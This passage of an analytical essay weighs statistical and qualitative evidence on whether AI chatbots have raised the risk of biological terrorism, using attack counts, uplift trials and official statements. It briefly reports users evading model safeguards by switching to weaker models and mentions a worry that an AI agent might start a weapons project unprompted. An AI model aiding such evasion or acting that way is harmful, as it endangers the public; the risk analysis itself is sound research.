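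A finding that AI gives no help applies only to the models tested, and four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running. Evidence of a large benefit would stay relevant for as long as people could get the tested models or better ones without effective safeguards. Sceptics therefore need a series of negative trials, whereas one convincing positive result would be enough to support the opposing view. METR recommends a new trial about every six months, and Active Site planned to publish its follow-up before the end of 2026.

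Even a decisive trial would settle only one of the two weights in the intermediate view, the one on ability. The forecaster who earlier gave a 70% chance that AI had increased ability and an 80% chance that intent was unchanged arrived at 0.60% a year. A striking positive trial that raised the 70% to 95% would move the forecast to 0.75%, and a large negative trial that lowered it to 30% would move the forecast to 0.35%. The people in these trials are paid volunteers who have agreed to follow safety rules, so their success rates can't be used to estimate how many others would use the same skills to kill.

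## What attack counts could show, and how soon

Only real cases can show how many people try to use disease as a weapon. Most are small or fail, but they are far more common than epidemics, so forecasters could notice a change in their number much sooner. If epidemics occur at Righetti's central estimate of 0.15% a year, forecasters who counted only epidemics would need about 1,200 years, on average, to gather strong evidence that the rate had tripled, compared with between four and five years if they counted attempts to obtain a biological agent.

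### Counting pursuits

START's database has 13 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which an individual pursued a biological agent other than a toxin, or about 0.4 a year. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI has tripled that rate to 1.2. If cases arise independently at a constant average rate, the Bayes factor in favour of a tripling after *n* cases in *T* years is

3^*n* × e^(−0.8*T*)

Each case multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 3, because a case is three times as probable at that rate. Each year also multiplies the odds by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45, because the higher rate means 0.8 more expected cases a year, which makes time without a case less probable. A forecaster who starts by giving the higher rate a 20% probability would drop to 10% after a year with no cases, rise to 25% after a year with one and reach 50% after a year with two.

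To find how fast the evidence builds up on average, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is *n* ln 3 − 0.8*T*. If the true rate is now 1.2, the forecaster can expect 1.2 cases a year, so the logarithm grows each year by

1.2 × ln 3 − 0.8 ≈ 0.52

Evidence of 10 to 1 corresponds to ln 10, or about 2.30, and 2.30 divided by 0.52 is about 4.4 years. If the rate is still 0.4, the yearly change is

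0.4 × ln 3 − 0.8 ≈ −0.36

and the forecaster needs about 6.4 years to reach 10-to-1 evidence against a tripling. The size of the supposed rise makes a great difference:

| Supposed rise in pursuits | Years to 10-to-1 evidence for it, if it is real | Years to 10-to-1 evidence against it, if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 81 | 91 |
| Twice | 15 | 19 |
| Three times | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Ten times | 0.4 | 0.9 |

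The Active Site trial suggested a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical laboratory task. If the number of pursuits rose by the same proportion, probably nobody alive today would live long enough to detect the increase from the count.

These are averages, and chance matters a good deal with so few cases. After 4.4 years, a forecaster would need six cases to pass odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a tripling, since five would give only about 7 to 1. Even if the rate had tripled, the chance of seeing at least six cases by then would be only about 44%. False alarms are less of a worry, because at the old rate the chance of six or more is only about 1%.

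The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the old rate, but 13 cases are compatible with about 0.2 to 0.7 a year. The present rate may be closer to the lower end, because Binder found a general decline in plots and attacks since about 2000. Suppose the rate had fallen to 0.2 before AI tripled it to 0.6. A forecaster who compared 0.4 with 1.2 would, on average, slowly gather evidence against a rise that had happened, because 0.6 cases a year fit a rate of 0.4 better than a rate of 1.2.

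### The long peace

Scholars of war have had a similar argument for decades, with much better data. Large wars between states have been rare since 1945, and some historians see this "long peace" as a lasting change. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies conflict, examined wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He explains in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that any apparent trend is an illusion if the process that produces wars does not change over time, and that researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which conflicts they choose and what they measure.

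Clauset (2018) simulated wars from a process with no trend and found that quiet periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual. He concluded that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before researchers could distinguish it statistically from chance. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, takes a similar view. It quotes a Victorian writer who, just after his country had gone to war, thought that wars were clearly becoming rarer, citing the nearly forty years of peace before it.

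Clauset was testing for a fall in the rate of wars, while people who worry about AI suspect a rise in the rate of bioterrorist attacks, but the difficulty is the same. He argues that we can't yet rule out, from the dates and sizes of wars alone, that the long peace is an accident, though he doesn't claim that it is one. Anyone who believes the peace is more than an accident has to argue from its causes, such as nuclear weapons or trade, much as forecasters of bioterrorism have to argue from motive and skill.

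The parallel with war is weaker for small events. Wars of very different sizes seem to follow one statistical pattern, and a border clash can grow into a major war, so a count of smaller wars gives some information about larger ones. Because a poisoned letter can't grow into an epidemic, a forecaster who uses small biological incidents this way has to show that the people behind them resemble those who might start an epidemic.

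### Cases that never become public

Righetti found about 0.3 publicly known cases a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, but some experts he consulted believed the true number was above ten. If they are right, the public hears of at most about 3% of cases.

If only a small share of cases becomes public, forecasters take longer to detect a change, but they aren't misled as long as that share stays the same, since a tripling of real cases would still triple the public ones. From a baseline of 0.3 public cases a year, finding 10-to-1 evidence of that tripling would take about six years on average. An agency that saw all ten real cases a year would need about nine weeks. Officials could therefore have good reasons for alarm that don't yet show in the public data, but outsiders couldn't check whether officials had such reasons.

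A change in the share of cases that become public is a much bigger problem for the method. If the public began to hear of 9% of cases rather than 3%, the count would triple even if no more people were trying to make a weapon. This could easily happen, because worries about AI lead people to look harder for cases. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre this year. The count could also fall misleadingly if START's researchers, who have lost their government funding, can't keep their database up to date.

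AI companies have become a new source of cases because they can see what people ask. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biological cases the company investigated, and says that AI providers can see activity that even governments can't. Most of the work it describes had links to state institutions and could serve medicine as well as weapons, so it does not belong in a count of terrorist plots. But earlier researchers could not have found such cases, and if a database began to include similar ones involving private individuals, its count would jump in 2026 even if behaviour had not changed.

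Other cases may be known only to the AI company. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons but did not alert the authorities, which no federal rule required it to do. People familiar with such exchanges at several companies could not tell whether the users were trying to make weapons or only testing what the chatbots would answer. Current and former employees said that questions about mass killing were becoming more common, but the number of chatbot users is also growing, so the count would mean little unless divided by the number of users.

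Researchers could guard against some of these errors by recording how each case was discovered. If only cases reported by AI companies increased, better detection would be the more likely explanation. That explanation would be weaker if arrests following tip-offs from relatives and neighbours rose by the same proportion.

### Copycats, delays and safeguards

The formula treats every case as independent, but attackers copy each other. Six cases in 4.4 years would give a Bayes factor of about 21 for a tripling. If three of the six attackers were imitating the other three, and the forecaster counts only the originals, the factor falls to about 0.8, which is very slight evidence against a tripling. The forecaster would have to remove imitators from the 13 older cases too, which would lower the baseline and restore some of the evidence for a tripling. With so few cases, the result may depend on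 whether one attacker was imitating another.

But delays could make AI's effect slow to appear in attack counts. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect extremists to adopt AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The public may then not learn of this use for several more years. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026, writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group had used AI in its operations since 2023. She published her study in July 2026.

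If a tripling of pursuits took two years to show up in the public count, the count would look normal for those two years and provide about 2-to-1 evidence that nothing had changed. Later data would have to outweigh that evidence, so the forecaster would reach 10-to-1 evidence for the change nearly eight years after it happened, rather than 4.4 years without the delay.

Safeguards could also keep the count low. A person refused help by a chatbot may give up before doing anything that the police or a journalist would notice. A flat count would then be a fair guide to the risk while the safeguards last, but not to the risk if someone released an equally capable model without them. Safeguards can also reduce the danger without changing the count. In one of Anthropic's cases, blocks on the company's stronger models led a researcher to do all the work with its weakest ones, which Anthropic judged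 had given mostly clerical help. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and outsiders can't read the conversations. If its account is right, the researcher was as active as before but got much less help.

### Which cases would matter most

More attempts do not necessarily mean a greater risk of an epidemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent person is behind one in twenty of the 0.4 pursuits a year, that each of those pursuits has a 5% chance of causing an epidemic, and that the others have no chance. The yearly risk is then 0.1%. If AI triples the number of pursuits by attracting only incompetent people, the risk is still 0.1%. If pursuits stay at 0.4 a year but a competent person is now behind one in four, the risk rises to 0.5%, and a forecaster who tracked only the number of pursuits would miss the increase.

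Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more conflict outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly by raising the success rate of attempts and partly by increasing their number. They say the true effect could be smaller or much larger than they think, especially for biological attacks.

A forecaster could use a more relevant count by including only attempts by competent people. In this example, those attempts would rise from 0.02 a year to 0.1, and it would take about 28 years on average to find 10-to-1 evidence of the change. Each attempt would be stronger evidence, however, because it would be five times as probable after the change as before it. A single one would raise a 20% probability of a change to about 56%.

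The clearest sign of increased competence would be an untrained person getting much further than untrained plotters used to. Police reports often leave unclear what a plotter achieved, so investigators would have to publish that as well as what the person wanted to do. A long list of people who bought castor beans and got no further would be evidence about motive, but little evidence about whether AI had made anyone more capable.

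The type of agent matters as well as the number of attacks. Every biological attack or attempt in Binder's data since 2011 has used a toxin, so even one serious attempt with an agent that spreads between people would break a pattern that has held for more than a decade. Two or three such attempts within a few years would deserve more attention than a tripling in the number of ricin letters.

It is harder to show that AI made a difference. So many people now use chatbots that the police will find AI conversations on plotters' phones whether or not the conversations helped. If 60% of plotters would consult a chatbot even if its advice didn't help, and 80% would if it did, finding such a conversation gives a Bayes factor of only 1.3. The evidence would be much stronger if records showed that a plotter had failed repeatedly, asked a model what was wrong and then succeeded.

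Juelich's interviews come closer to this than most evidence. Former members told her that AI had been important in helping them learn to arm drones, and a former commander said it gave them accuracy in work where trial and error could kill. They had direct experience and no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's role. But they couldn't know how quickly they would have learned without it, and their accounts concern drones and explosives, where a group can test its work and see at once whether it has failed.

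### What officials and companies have said

No public source has yet traced a biological attack to help from AI. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He was most worried about AI's potential, "not yet realised", to change what is possible with biological weapons.

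McCallum also said that many terrorists had long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons but had not found them easy to get. This supports the view that attacks have been rare because they are difficult, rather than because terrorists lack interest. But the remark covers all three kinds of weapon, not epidemics in particular.

Anthropic was similarly careful a month earlier, when it took its five cases as evidence of serious research by state-linked groups that were evading its controls, and "not of the imminence" of biological threats that Claude, its AI model, was making worse. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These findings are more relevant to government programmes than to the lone attackers in Righetti's model.

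Juelich's article is the most recent of these statements, since it discusses a US government report from 18 November. She writes that terrorists' known uses of AI "have not yet reached the catastrophic threshold" of mass-casualty attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* addresses a separate worry, that an AI agent might start a weapons project without any human attacker, and finds no public evidence that one has.

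These statements justify lowering the probability of "changed" only slightly. There had been no attacks with anything but a toxin for more than a decade before chatbots became capable, so a few more years without one are close to what both sides would have predicted. The statements would be stronger evidence if they covered failed plots in detail, for example if a security service said it had examined every biological plot of the past three years and found that none of the plotters had got further than people did in 2015.

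### Predicting the first attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues imagine that such an attack has already happened and ask how it came about. They look for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help may occur.

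In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper says he thinks a very large attack will probably involve either a poorly protected model that a company runs on its own computers or an "open-weight" model, which its developer has published so that anyone can run it. He says a company that uses all the available safeguards can make a model it runs itself very secure against misuse, though not perfectly, while open-weight models are hard to protect at all.

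This prediction covers biological and chemical attacks as well as cyberattacks, and an attack could show that it is wrong. If the first attacker turned out to have used a well-protected model, forecasters who expect safeguards to remove most of the added risk would have to reconsider. But the prediction is only about how an attack would happen if there were one, so it doesn't give the probability of an attack next year, and years without an attack aren't evidence for or against it.

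The threshold is also far below the toll of an epidemic. Casper and his co-authors count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, figures that some AI laws use. The salmonella attack in Oregon put about 45 people in hospital, so it would have fallen just short if "serious" means requiring hospitalization. The anthrax letters could have qualified only through the cost of the clean-up. An attack that qualified might still use a chemical or a toxin, and a cyberattack could cause $1 billion in damage but reveal little about biology.

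Scoring the predictions would require investigators to find out who was responsible for each attack and which model, if any, had helped. According to a Homeland Security News Wire summary of work by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, methods for tracing biological attacks have improved since 2001, but the United States is still not fully ready to identify who carries out the next one. If investigators found the attacker, an AI company's records could show its model's responses. Someone who had run an open-weight model at home would have left no such records, so the police could recover the conversations only if they were still on the computer.
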